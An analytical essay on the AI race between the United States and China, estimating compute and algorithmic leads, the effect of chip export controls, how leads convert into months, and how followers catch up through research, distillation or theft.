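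Serving customers also uses compute that could otherwise go to research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, which would leave roughly 870,000 H100e for research and training. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A hypothetical Chinese developer with 500,000 H100e and few customers might use 80% of it for research. It would trail OpenAI by 3.5 to 1 in total compute but only 2.2 to 1 in research compute.

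Parrack points out that the leader can also choose how to divide its compute. If the United States had 9 times as much compute as China and matched China in putting half of China's total into research, it would have 17 times as much left over (8.5 units against 0.5). Parrack says that each leading American developer could match China's research with a small fraction of its own compute. This is plausible if China's research is spread across many companies. If China pooled its research compute, it would have about 0.8 million H100e at the same 9 to 1 ratio, nearly half of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

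### Chip generations and the sale of Nvidia chips

Officials sometimes measure the lead in chips by generations, as Sullivan did when describing the old goal of staying a couple of generations ahead. A generation is a chip design and its variants. The H100 and its 2024 upgrade, the H200, belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which came before Blackwell and Rubin.

One way to measure the lead in years is to find when the leader first shipped a chip as good as the follower's best. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, due in late 2026, has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100 and similar memory speed. The H100 began shipping in 2022, so Epoch AI estimates that Huawei is about four years behind. It expects the gap to remain three to four years until at least 2030. In June 2025, the White House estimated that Chinese chips were only one to two years behind.

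Performance doesn't rise evenly from one chip generation to the next, and a newer chip can be slower than an older one. ChinaTalk counts Huawei's older Ascend 910C as 0.77 of an H100 and the newer 950 as about half of one. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the 950 smaller because smaller chips are less likely to contain a defect, which makes them cheaper to produce in quantity.

American export controls have mostly set limits on chip performance, and Nvidia has designed chips to stay within them. After the first limits in October 2022, Nvidia sold China the H800, which was about as fast as the H100 at arithmetic but had slower connections to other chips. The US government banned the H800 a year later, and Nvidia replaced it with the much weaker H20.

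In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a license for the H20, which stopped sales, and in July it reversed the decision. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume sales to get China to restart shipments of important supply-chain materials. This trade bargain did not depend on how far behind Chinese chips were. Sacks supported resuming sales to keep Chinese developers using American technology. China then restricted H20 imports.

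The export rules of January 2026 could let Chinese companies buy the H200, one of Nvidia's Hopper chips. It was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips, but developers were still using Hopper chips for the most demanding work. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used them in December 2025. Developers have generally kept using older chips to train frontier models for about four years.

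The number of chips sold can matter more than their generation. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100. One think tank thought China could buy 890,000 H200s under the new rules, which would match Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire 2026 output in computing power. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), sales of three million would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. IFP says that making H200s for China would use manufacturing capacity that could have made chips for American customers, so these sales could also reduce the American total.

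Export decisions affect new purchases sooner than they affect the total stock. Alexander's post cites IFP projections, made before the H200 decision, of how much compute the United States and China would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling, and about twice as much if it sold China large numbers of a newer chip then under discussion.

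The policy was still unsettled in December 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice between bargaining with China over controls and enforcing them strictly, but called a middle path more likely. Pensalwar (2026), in *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*, expected new controls and urged Congress to go further.

### Audited disclosure of compute use

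Outsiders know least about how developers divide their compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly publish this information and let an independent auditor check it, so that outsiders can verify that a company is keeping to a limit on research compute. Such a limit is one way to pace AI development.

A company would first log every job on its chips, recording the chip type and hours used. It would then convert the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs by purpose using both AI and human reviewers. Finally, it would publish the share of compute in each category. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research that makes models more capable, 19% to serve customers, and 4% for other research, including safety. Another 4% runs filters that look for misuse, and 7% is idle.

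These reports would replace guesses about how a company divides its compute between research and serving customers. For a company with as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, the difference between half and 64% of the total is about 240,000 H100e, or roughly the compute of three Horinger data centers. A company can also train a new model on what its current model writes, and the reports would show how much of the work done for customers is used this way.

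Sorting the jobs would be the hardest part, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety, but they concede that many cases would be unclear. An auditor would also have to check that a company had not left any chips out of the log. Percentages alone do not show which of two companies has more research compute, so comparing them would also require each company's total. A comparison with China would require Chinese developers to publish audited figures too.

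## How a lead in algorithms is estimated

A developer with fewer chips than its rival can still train the better model if it gets more out of each operation. Researchers describe this with effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as

E = A × C,

where C is the compute in a training run and A is the developer's compute efficiency relative to a fixed baseline. An efficiency of 3 means that the developer needs a third as much compute as the baseline method to reach the same capability.

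Suppose a leader trains a model with 10 units of compute at an efficiency of 2, and a follower uses 4 units at an efficiency of 6. The leader's effective compute is 20 and the follower's is 24, so the follower should have the better model even though the leader used 2.5 times as much compute.

Analysts can't observe algorithmic efficiency (A) directly, so they infer it from how capable a model is and how much compute its developer used. The estimate therefore includes everything that improves a model apart from the amount of training compute. That includes better data, so "algorithms" is a loose name for it. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that leading companies regularly find improvements worth about a 1.2-fold increase in compute, sometimes a 2-fold increase, and occasionally a 10-fold increase. Companies usually use the savings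 to train a better model instead of spending less.

### Working backward from test scores

The simplest method is to choose a level of capability and measure how quickly the training compute needed to reach it falls. The estimate can be far off when it is based on few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that a fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year.

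Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the ECI, used a statistical model instead. They assumed that

capability = k × ln C + b,

where k is how much a model gains from extra compute and b is the quality of its algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

Frontier models alone give a poor estimate of k, because newer ones usually have both more compute and better algorithms. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k from three families of Meta models. The models within each family differ in size but share the same data and algorithms, so differences in their capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier, so the compute needed for a given capability was falling by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

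The result depends heavily on which family supplies k.

| Model family | k | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times |

With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50 times.

A rough calculation shows why the range is so wide. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the frontier gained 0.55 units a year, so effective compute grew by a factor of e^(0.55/k) a year. The compute behind notable models grew about 4.1 times a year, and the calculation attributes the rest of the growth to algorithms. The same test scores fit a k of 0.20 or 0.12. If k is 0.20, effective compute grew 16-fold a year and algorithms improved about 4-fold. If k is 0.12, effective compute grew 98-fold a year and algorithms improved 24-fold.

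It is hard to tell how much of the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss came from compute and how much from research. If gw is right, the fall reflects both more compute and two years of research. OpenAI did not publish how much compute each model used.

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of pretraining in models released up to 2023, estimated that algorithms improve about threefold a year. This older estimate is still widely quoted, but its 95% range, recalculated on newer data, is 1.5 to 64 times. Anson Ho, who worked on the study and wrote the Epoch AI article, now guesses 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He also concedes that the study was flawed in assuming that all developers had equally good software at any given date. Because that assumption rules out a lead in algorithms, the study's estimate can't show one.

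Agreement between estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that imply the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every six to eight months, or falls by a factor of about three or four each year. But one of these sources is the 2024 study, and another is a figure that Amodei offered as a guess.

### Reasoning, data and scale

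Some gains in A have little to do with better training algorithms. Reasoning models use extra compute at inference, which C leaves out. They have also had extra reinforcement learning, and developers rarely publish how much compute that took. An analyst who counted only pretraining compute would credit algorithms with the 22-point ECI gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. Epoch AI lists one estimate that early reasoning models improved as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have with roughly 10 times the training compute.

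Better data may account for even more. Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argued that it explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), tested this idea using one published training recipe and one public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models with different combinations of recipe and data, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while the same switch in recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

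The experiment supports Millidge, but only for small models. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, tens of millions of times fewer than the hypothetical 90-day run at Huawei's Horinger data center described earlier. They suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to absorb mediocre text. They also think newer recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that a test on small models would not show.

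Efficiency gains measured separately also don't fully multiply when combined. Patel and Han's two gains multiply to 44 times, but the newest recipe and data together improved efficiency by about 15 times over the six years (1.57 times a year). In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) combined several improvements to model design and measured a gain of 7.9 times, while the product of the separate gains was 21.7 times. Multiplying the gains from a developer's published innovations is therefore likely to overstate its efficiency.

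Gundlach and colleagues' more important finding is that some improvements save more compute at larger scales. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By extrapolating this trend and including other known improvements, they estimated a total gain by 2023 of about 3,400 times for a developer at the frontier, but under 100 times for one working with very little compute. The 2024 study had estimated a gain of 22,000 times over the same period.

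The rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of transformers whose compute grows each year and which all use the same further improvement, worth a constant factor of 2. The efficiency of these models rises 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but doesn't rise at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. The rise against the LSTM requires no new inventions, since the models benefit more from the transformer architecture as they grow.

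In a comparison between developers, A can therefore change with C. The follower in the opening example had an efficiency of 6 with 4 units of compute, and might have a higher or lower one with 10. Two developers who use the same published method may also gain unequally, because the one with more compute can get more from it. The evidence for large models is indirect, because Gundlach and colleagues' experiments used fewer than 10¹⁸ operations and they extrapolated to about 10²².

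### How much developers differ

The broadest comparison of developers is by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, published in February. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated each model's training compute as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens in its training data. Then they fitted the equation

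ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder,

where *y* is the score after a correction for guessing. The period term covers progress that all developers share. The developer term is the "secret sauce", and the remainder is whatever is peculiar to one model.

Dividing a period's term by 0.789 and raising 10 to the result converts the term into a multiple of compute. The last period's term is 0.692, so the multiple is 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. A developer in the first period, which ended in September 2023, would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to reach a given score as one in the last period, which began in July 2024. That is about 3.5 times a year, between the 2024 study's estimate and Ho and colleagues'. However, in the regression the whole gain comes between the first and middle periods, with no further progress after that, so the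 yearly rate is uncertain.

Some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same score. The table shows results for five developers relative to small developers, with ranges based on the published standard errors.

| Developer | Compute efficiency | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 60.5 | 37–99 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2–550 |
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | 7 | 2–22 |
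| Google | 6 | 2–19 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6–8 |

The figure of 61 is a poor guide to the race at the frontier. Microsoft's best-known models in this period, the Phi series, were small and relied heavily on synthetic data, meaning text written by other models. The range for OpenAI is too wide to establish whether the company was more efficient than DeepSeek. Efficiency also varied among models from the same developer. Even after Mertens and colleagues allowed for compute and date, a model near the top used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom. A single impressive model is therefore weak evidence that its developer has better algorithms.

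Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They mainly compare Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training compute, which by itself would more than explain the improvement in score.

The study's compute figure for GPT-4.5 is probably too high. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute it used, and the study relied on a third party's estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. A 90-day run of that size at 30% of peak speed would take about 1.7 million H100s calculating with 16-bit numbers, or half as many with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's figures suggest that all of OpenAI had the equivalent of only about 400,000 H100s at the end of 2024, two months before the model's release. GPT-4.5 also appears unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model in the regression,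 as it would if its compute were overestimated.

The main conclusion holds despite this problem. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the estimated compute, compute would still account for about 85% of the improvement under the equation. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the third-party estimates and again found that compute was the main driver. However, they left out reasoning models, which have been the most capable models since late 2024.

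Algorithms may account for more than a tenth or a fifth of the gap between two rivals. The 80% to 90% comes from a comparison across time in which compute grew by a factor of thousands, whereas two leading developers at the same date have much more similar amounts. If a Chinese developer has 3.5 times less compute than an American one, as Parrack estimates, an efficiency advantage of 3.5 times would make up for the difference, and advantages of that size are common in the study.

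### Whether DeepSeek was unusually efficient

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, led many people to think that a Chinese company had found a much cheaper way to build AI. DeepSeek reported a training cost of about $6 million, and in a popular version of the story, American companies had spent billions on the same thing. Nvidia's share price fell about 17% after DeepSeek followed V3 with R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025.

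Amodei replied that V3 was at best on the existing trend. Anthropic's comparable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had cost "a few $10M's" to train, not billions. If the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year, a model as good as Sonnet should have cost about a quarter as much a year later. Amodei judged V3 worse than Sonnet by a factor of about 2 in effective compute, which would halve the expected cost again. A developer following the trend could therefore have trained V3 for about an eighth of what Sonnet cost.

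V3 reached half of Sonnet's effective compute, E, with an eighth of its C, so its A was four times as high, which is one year's normal progress. But Amodei's dates put the two models only seven to ten months apart, and over that period the trend predicts that V3 would cost 4.5 to 6.3 times less than Sonnet. V3 was five times cheaper and on trend if Sonnet cost $30 million, but eight times cheaper and somewhat ahead of the trend if Sonnet cost $50 million. Amodei didn't give the exact cost, and he had a reason to play down a competitor's achievement.

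The case for a modest Chinese edge in particular techniques is stronger. Amodei credits DeepSeek with "genuine and impressive innovations", including a more efficient way of storing a model's working memory of earlier text. In a discussion of *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*, some readers thought he had still undersold the work. One pointed to R1-Zero, a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained to reason by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked solutions. The organizers of a well-known reasoning benchmark considered R1-Zero more significant than R1.

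Overall, the evidence is against a large Chinese lead in algorithms. Mertens and colleagues' estimate for DeepSeek is lower than their estimates for the other nine developers they name, though its range overlaps with most of the others. Amodei also set aside reports that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of American models. Such training could have lowered V3's cost without a better algorithm.

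If Amodei is right that DeepSeek was on trend, it was about as efficient in late 2024 as an American developer would have been by then, and it lacked compute rather than efficient algorithms. Staying on trend is still an achievement for a follower, and Amodei acknowledges that no Chinese company had previously been the first to demonstrate the expected fall in cost.

The $6 million figure for DeepSeek's V3 also covers only one training run. Press reports said DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion, and Amodei guessed that the big American companies had only two or three times as many. Most of DeepSeek's compute would have gone to finding the methods that made V3 cheap to train.

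### The compute needed to discover algorithms

If better algorithms come from experiments, a lead in compute should help produce a lead in algorithms. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (July 2025), Barnett tried to measure how much compute these experiments need. Barnett identified 36 innovations used in pretraining Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, then estimated the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one.

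Many of the algorithmic advances Barnett studied needed surprisingly little computing power to develop. About half would have been possible on eight H100 chips, and a quarter took almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. The transformer's inventors used one machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100. Barnett concluded that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which already have enough hardware for this kind of work.

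That conclusion is probably too strong. Barnett counted only published experiments, and left out failed attempts, most of the later work of checking that an idea holds up in large models, and whatever closed developers have kept secret. Half of the innovations also need not provide half of the gains. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the move from the LSTM to the transformer accounts for 72% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. The transformer was cheap to invent, but most of its value appeared only when developers trained much larger models.

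A follower with few chips is at a disadvantage in testing algorithmic improvements. If it can't run large tests, it may discard an improvement that matters only at scale because it looks unremarkable in a small experiment, or waste its one big training run on an improvement that works only in small experiments. The experiments are also getting bigger. Among innovations that took a measurable amount of compute, Barnett found that the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation would need around 1,000 H100s by 2028, which is still far fewer than DeepSeek reportedly had in 2025.

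Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that skilled labor can substitute for some of this compute. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that the company roughly doubled its speed largely because AI did more of the research, without running short of compute for experiments. Davidson takes this as evidence against the strongest claims that compute limits algorithmic progress, but thinks compute could still become a limit later, especially if the best remaining algorithms work only at larger scales.

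## How compute and algorithms are converted into time

A ratio between two developers' compute becomes a number of months once one knows how fast compute grows. If the leader's compute grows *g*-fold each year, then *t* years ago it had *g*ᵗ times less than it has now. It was at the follower's present level when *g*ᵗ equaled R, the ratio between the two. Solving for *t* gives

t = ln R / ln g.

Suppose the leader has 10 times the follower's compute, and the compute in its training runs grows fourfold a year. Then *t* = 2.30/1.39 = 1.66 years, or about 20 months. At the same growth rate, a 3.5-fold lead converts to about 11 months.

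If the leader's compute quadruples each year, a follower with a tenth as much is about 20 months behind in compute. Its models can be less far behind if its algorithms are as good as the leader's, because the leader's models of 20 months ago used older, less efficient algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and the follower can match the leader's models of 11 months ago. If the leader has only 3.5 times the follower's compute, the follower can match its models of six months ago.

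Current growth rates change these figures somewhat. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Ho and colleagues' test scores implied that efficiency improved sixfold a year, and Anson Ho later guessed tenfold.

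| What grows each year | Growth (g) | 10-fold lead | 3.5-fold lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 4-fold | 4 | 20 months | 11 months |
| Compute 5-fold | 5 | 17 months | 9 months |
| Compute 4-fold, efficiency 3-fold | 12 | 11 months | 6 months |
| Compute 5-fold, efficiency 2.5-fold | 12.5 | 11 months | 6 months |
| Compute 5-fold, efficiency 6-fold | 30 | 8 months | 4 months |
| Compute 5-fold, efficiency 10-fold | 50 | 7 months | 4 months |

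The conversion can also start from test scores, without a separate estimate of algorithmic progress. On Ho and colleagues' scale, multiplying compute by R adds *k* × ln R to a model's capability. With *k* at 0.168, a tenfold increase adds 0.39 units. The frontier gained 0.55 units a year, so a tenfold compute lead is equivalent to about eight months. Their lowest and highest values of *k* give six and ten months.

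Scott Alexander gives a longer conversion on Astral Codex Ten, equating a tenfold compute lead with one to two years, or half to one model generation, such as GPT-4 to GPT-5. Two years is a fair estimate of the lag in compute, but at current growth rates even one year is slightly too long for the lag between models. The 0.39 units are also only 37% of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on Ho and colleagues' scale, which is less than Alexander's half generation.

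### Why observed lags look too short

In Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang puts the American lead in models at six to nine months and the lead in compute at about seven to one. These figures seem to conflict, because a sevenfold lead equals 17 months if compute grows fourfold a year. But if effective compute, which includes algorithmic progress, grows 12-fold a year, the same lead equals nine months, which is within Wang's range. Much of the apparent mismatch therefore comes from leaving algorithms out of the conversion.

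Parrack similarly contrasts America's "multiyear lead on compute" with a lead of a few months in research and development. Both can be true. If a country's stock of chips doubles every nine months, as global sales do, a ninefold lead equals about 2.4 years of growth. Effective compute grows faster, so the same lead equals less than 11 months of its growth.

Companies also divide their country's compute among themselves. Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to 1 between leading developers converts to about six months, close to Epoch AI's seven-month average for the lag between American and Chinese models. But the compute gap is wider for some Chinese developers. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, made GLM-5.2, which CAISI placed six months behind the frontier. A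 tenfold lead in compute should correspond to about 11 months, so the division of national compute among companies does not explain GLM-5.2's shorter lag.

Differences in how developers use their compute explain some of it. If the follower puts 80% of its compute into research and training and the leader puts in 50%, a tenfold lead in total compute falls to about a sixfold lead in compute for research and training, or nine months. These shares are hypothetical, but Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of the company's actual allocation and proposes publishing this information regularly.

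Copying could account for the rest, but only if it helps the follower more than the leader. The formula already assumes that both developers have equally good algorithms, so borrowing in both directions doesn't change the result. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that training on a stronger model's outputs can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. A threefold reduction would cut a tenfold compute lead to 3.3-fold, or just under six months. That would be enough to explain GLM-5.2's position, but it doesn't show that Zhipu achieved such a reduction.

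Diminishing returns are a weaker explanation than they appear, because the conversion already has capability rising only with the logarithm of compute. For them to be the explanation, returns would have to fall faster than that at the largest scales. Ho and colleagues found the lowest *k* in the newest of their three model families, but three families are too few to establish a trend.

The tests may also miss part of the difference. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes models that keep improving when they use far more compute on a task than they ever used on one in training. CAISI's limit of 1 million weighted tokens on some tests could hide this ability, and a leader with many chips could use it more often. If so, the real lag is longer than the measured one, and the mismatch is smaller.

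The observed lag isn't enough to determine which explanation is right, because seven months corresponds to a fourfold lead in effective compute if *g* is 12 and a sevenfold lead if *g* is 30. That range includes Wang's national ratio and a figure close to Parrack's ratio between developers. Better estimates of algorithmic progress would narrow the range more than another count of chips would.

### From compute to research speed

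A leader can use its extra compute to find better algorithms as well as to train larger models. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both sides have equally capable AI. This is close to the square root of 3.5, which is 1.87, so research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. By the same rule, nine times the compute would make research three times as fast.

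Ryan Greenblatt uses a similar relation in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

research speed = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Labor here means how fast the staff work, including help from AI, and compute means the computing power they have for experiments. If labor stays the same, 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Greenblatt also considers compute exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, which would make research 1.5 to 2.4 times as fast. Greenblatt chose these exponents by judgment rather than measurement.

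When research speeds up, overall AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. Research that is 1.9 times as fast would therefore make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast, if training compute keeps growing at its old rate.

Parrack and Greenblatt get similar numbers for different reasons, so the similarity is weak support for either figure. In Greenblatt's equation, extra compute has a limited effect because labor stays fixed. Parrack's leader uses its compute to run more AI researchers as well as more experiments, so both inputs rise. Parrack attributes the smaller gain in speed to research parallelizing imperfectly. Researchers who work in parallel partly duplicate one another's work, so doubling their effort less than doubles progress, an effect that *Efficiency vs Capability in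 the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls "stepping on toes."

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far compute and labor can replace each other. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies responded by using much more compute per researcher, the two inputs are probably good substitutes.

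The result is an elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of compute to labor when their relative price changes by 1%. Greenblatt's equation requires an elasticity of exactly 1. Whitfill and Wu's basic model gave 2.58, which means labor can readily replace compute. Their other model, which counts experiments near the size of the largest training runs instead of raw compute, gave −0.10. This is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means adding labor doesn't help without more of these experiments.

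In the second model, the number of near-frontier experiments a developer can run depends on its research compute divided by the size of its largest training run. A leader that has 3.5 times the follower's research compute, and trains models with 3.5 times as much compute, can run no more of these experiments than the follower. Its research would therefore be no faster, even though its models would be better.

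The data are too poor to show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute. They concede that the assumption could badly distort the second estimate, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant.

Company budgets suggest a larger role for compute. The AI Futures Project notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labor. In an equation like Greenblatt's, a company that minimizes its costs spends on each input in proportion to its exponent. If half of OpenAI's compute goes to research and training, the exponent for compute would be 0.75, and a 3.5-fold compute lead would make research 2.6 times as fast. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and models compute as the only constraint on algorithmic progress.

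Anthropic's recent acceleration offers another check. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that if AI doubled the company's overall progress, it must have made algorithmic research two to three times as fast. If labor and compute matter about equally, that would take a four- to ninefold increase in the speed of labor. Cotra raises the figure to about tenfold because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

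That agreement is some evidence for a square-root relation, but informal reports of productivity have been unreliable. In April, Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, while Greenblatt's best guess was that the model had made staff only about 1.55 times as fast.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80%. The lower figure allows for the fact that a company has good reason to buy more compute for experiments when its researchers work faster. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, but compute for experiments is a separate quantity. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic relieved the bottleneck partly by adding chips, which would be harder for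 a follower under export controls.

### Compounding and convergence

Once AI does most of the research, compute supplies the labor as well as the experiments. In Greenblatt's equation, a leader with 3.5 times the compute could then have 3.5 times as much of both, so its research would be up to 3.5 times as fast instead of 1.8 times. Duplicated work would reduce the gain, but the same compute lead would still speed up research more than it does now.

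Better models would also make the leader's research more productive. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for this feedback to become self-sustaining, meaning that progress keeps accelerating even if staff and compute stop growing. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since coding agents appeared is 9%, though they think it has been rising.

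Open-weight models were about 8 ECI points behind closed ones in early 2026. Even at the lower figure of 9% per point, an 8-point advantage makes research about twice as productive (1.09⁸). At 15% per point, research becomes three times as productive. The follower's disadvantage is smaller if it can use the leader's public models in its own research.

The threshold also determines whether a lead in algorithms compounds. If two developers with the same staff and chips are six months apart and copy nothing from each other, the follower reaches every stage six months after the leader, so the lag stays constant. Above the threshold, the leader's algorithms improve by a larger percentage each month, and the ratio between the two developers' efficiency grows. Below it, the ratio shrinks. If the leader also has more compute, the lag itself can lengthen.

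If progress sped up, a lead of a few months could represent a large gap in capability. At 14 ECI points a year, a six-month lead equals 7 points. If progress became five times as fast, the same six months would equal 35 points, about one and a half times the gap between GPT-4 and o3, which OpenAI released two years apart. In effective compute, the lead would grow from 3.5-fold to about 500-fold.

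Some evidence suggests that research returns are high enough for compounding. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates that returns to research effort are between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. Above 1, the growing supply of AI researchers outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but the paper concludes that if they must, better software alone probably could not sustain the acceleration.

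Compounding also depends on algorithmic improvements that keep helping when compute stops growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that many improvements are worth more in larger training runs, so past progress overstates the progress to expect at a fixed scale. Davidson thinks the effect is small because companies probably measure their gains every few months, before training runs have grown much.

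The historical case for convergence is strong. *Decisive Economic Advantage* cites Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors, both of which eroded through diffusion, imitation and diminishing returns. A leader in AI also reaches the hard problems first, while a follower can often learn which approaches work without repeating the failed attempts. IFP adds that fully automated research might only keep progress at its present rate. Data could run short, or gains on problems with checkable answers might not carry over to messier work.

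*Decisive Economic Advantage* also tests when a lead would compound instead, by simulating a leader and a follower under 4,000 combinations of assumptions about AI progress, the use of AI in the economy and investment in compute. In 40% to 60% of the runs, depending on how long the initial lead lasted and how investment adjusted, the leader's income from AI reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing. AI that speeds up its own development played a part in 96% of these cases. The percentages depend on which assumptions were included, so they are not probabilities.

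In those simulations, the median time to a hundredfold income gap was about ten years when AI sped up its own development. A gap between models could open much sooner. Cotra thinks that a simple extrapolation of Anthropic's acceleration leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. But because ideas get harder to find, AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. A leader or follower planning for 2027 therefore can't safely assume that the gap will close as earlier technological leads did.

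## How a follower's progress depends on the leader's

A follower can catch up faster than its own chips and research would allow by using the leader's work. It can read the leader's papers, hire away its staff, train on its models' outputs, or steal its methods or models. These routes reduce different kinds of lead at different speeds.

| Route | Lead it reduces | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
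| Published research | Algorithms | Months, to reproduce the method and train a model |
| Staff who move | Algorithms, including unpublished ones | Months, mostly to train a model |
| Distillation | Capability, up to about the level of public models | Weeks or months after a release |
| Theft of algorithmic secrets | Algorithms, including unpublished ones | Months, mostly to train a model |
| Theft of weights | Capability, including that of unreleased models | Almost none |

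None of them gives the follower more chips, so a lead in compute survives all five.

### Papers and people

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that companies in both countries constantly take one another's ideas, which keeps the big companies within about a year of each other. Much of this is legal. Engineers can learn a lot about a rival's model by talking to it or reading its documentation, and companies hire rivals' researchers and ask them what they know. A government could stop some of this by isolating researchers on a military base, but many would quit.

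Copying from public information takes months. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers followed OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train a model with it, which might take three months.

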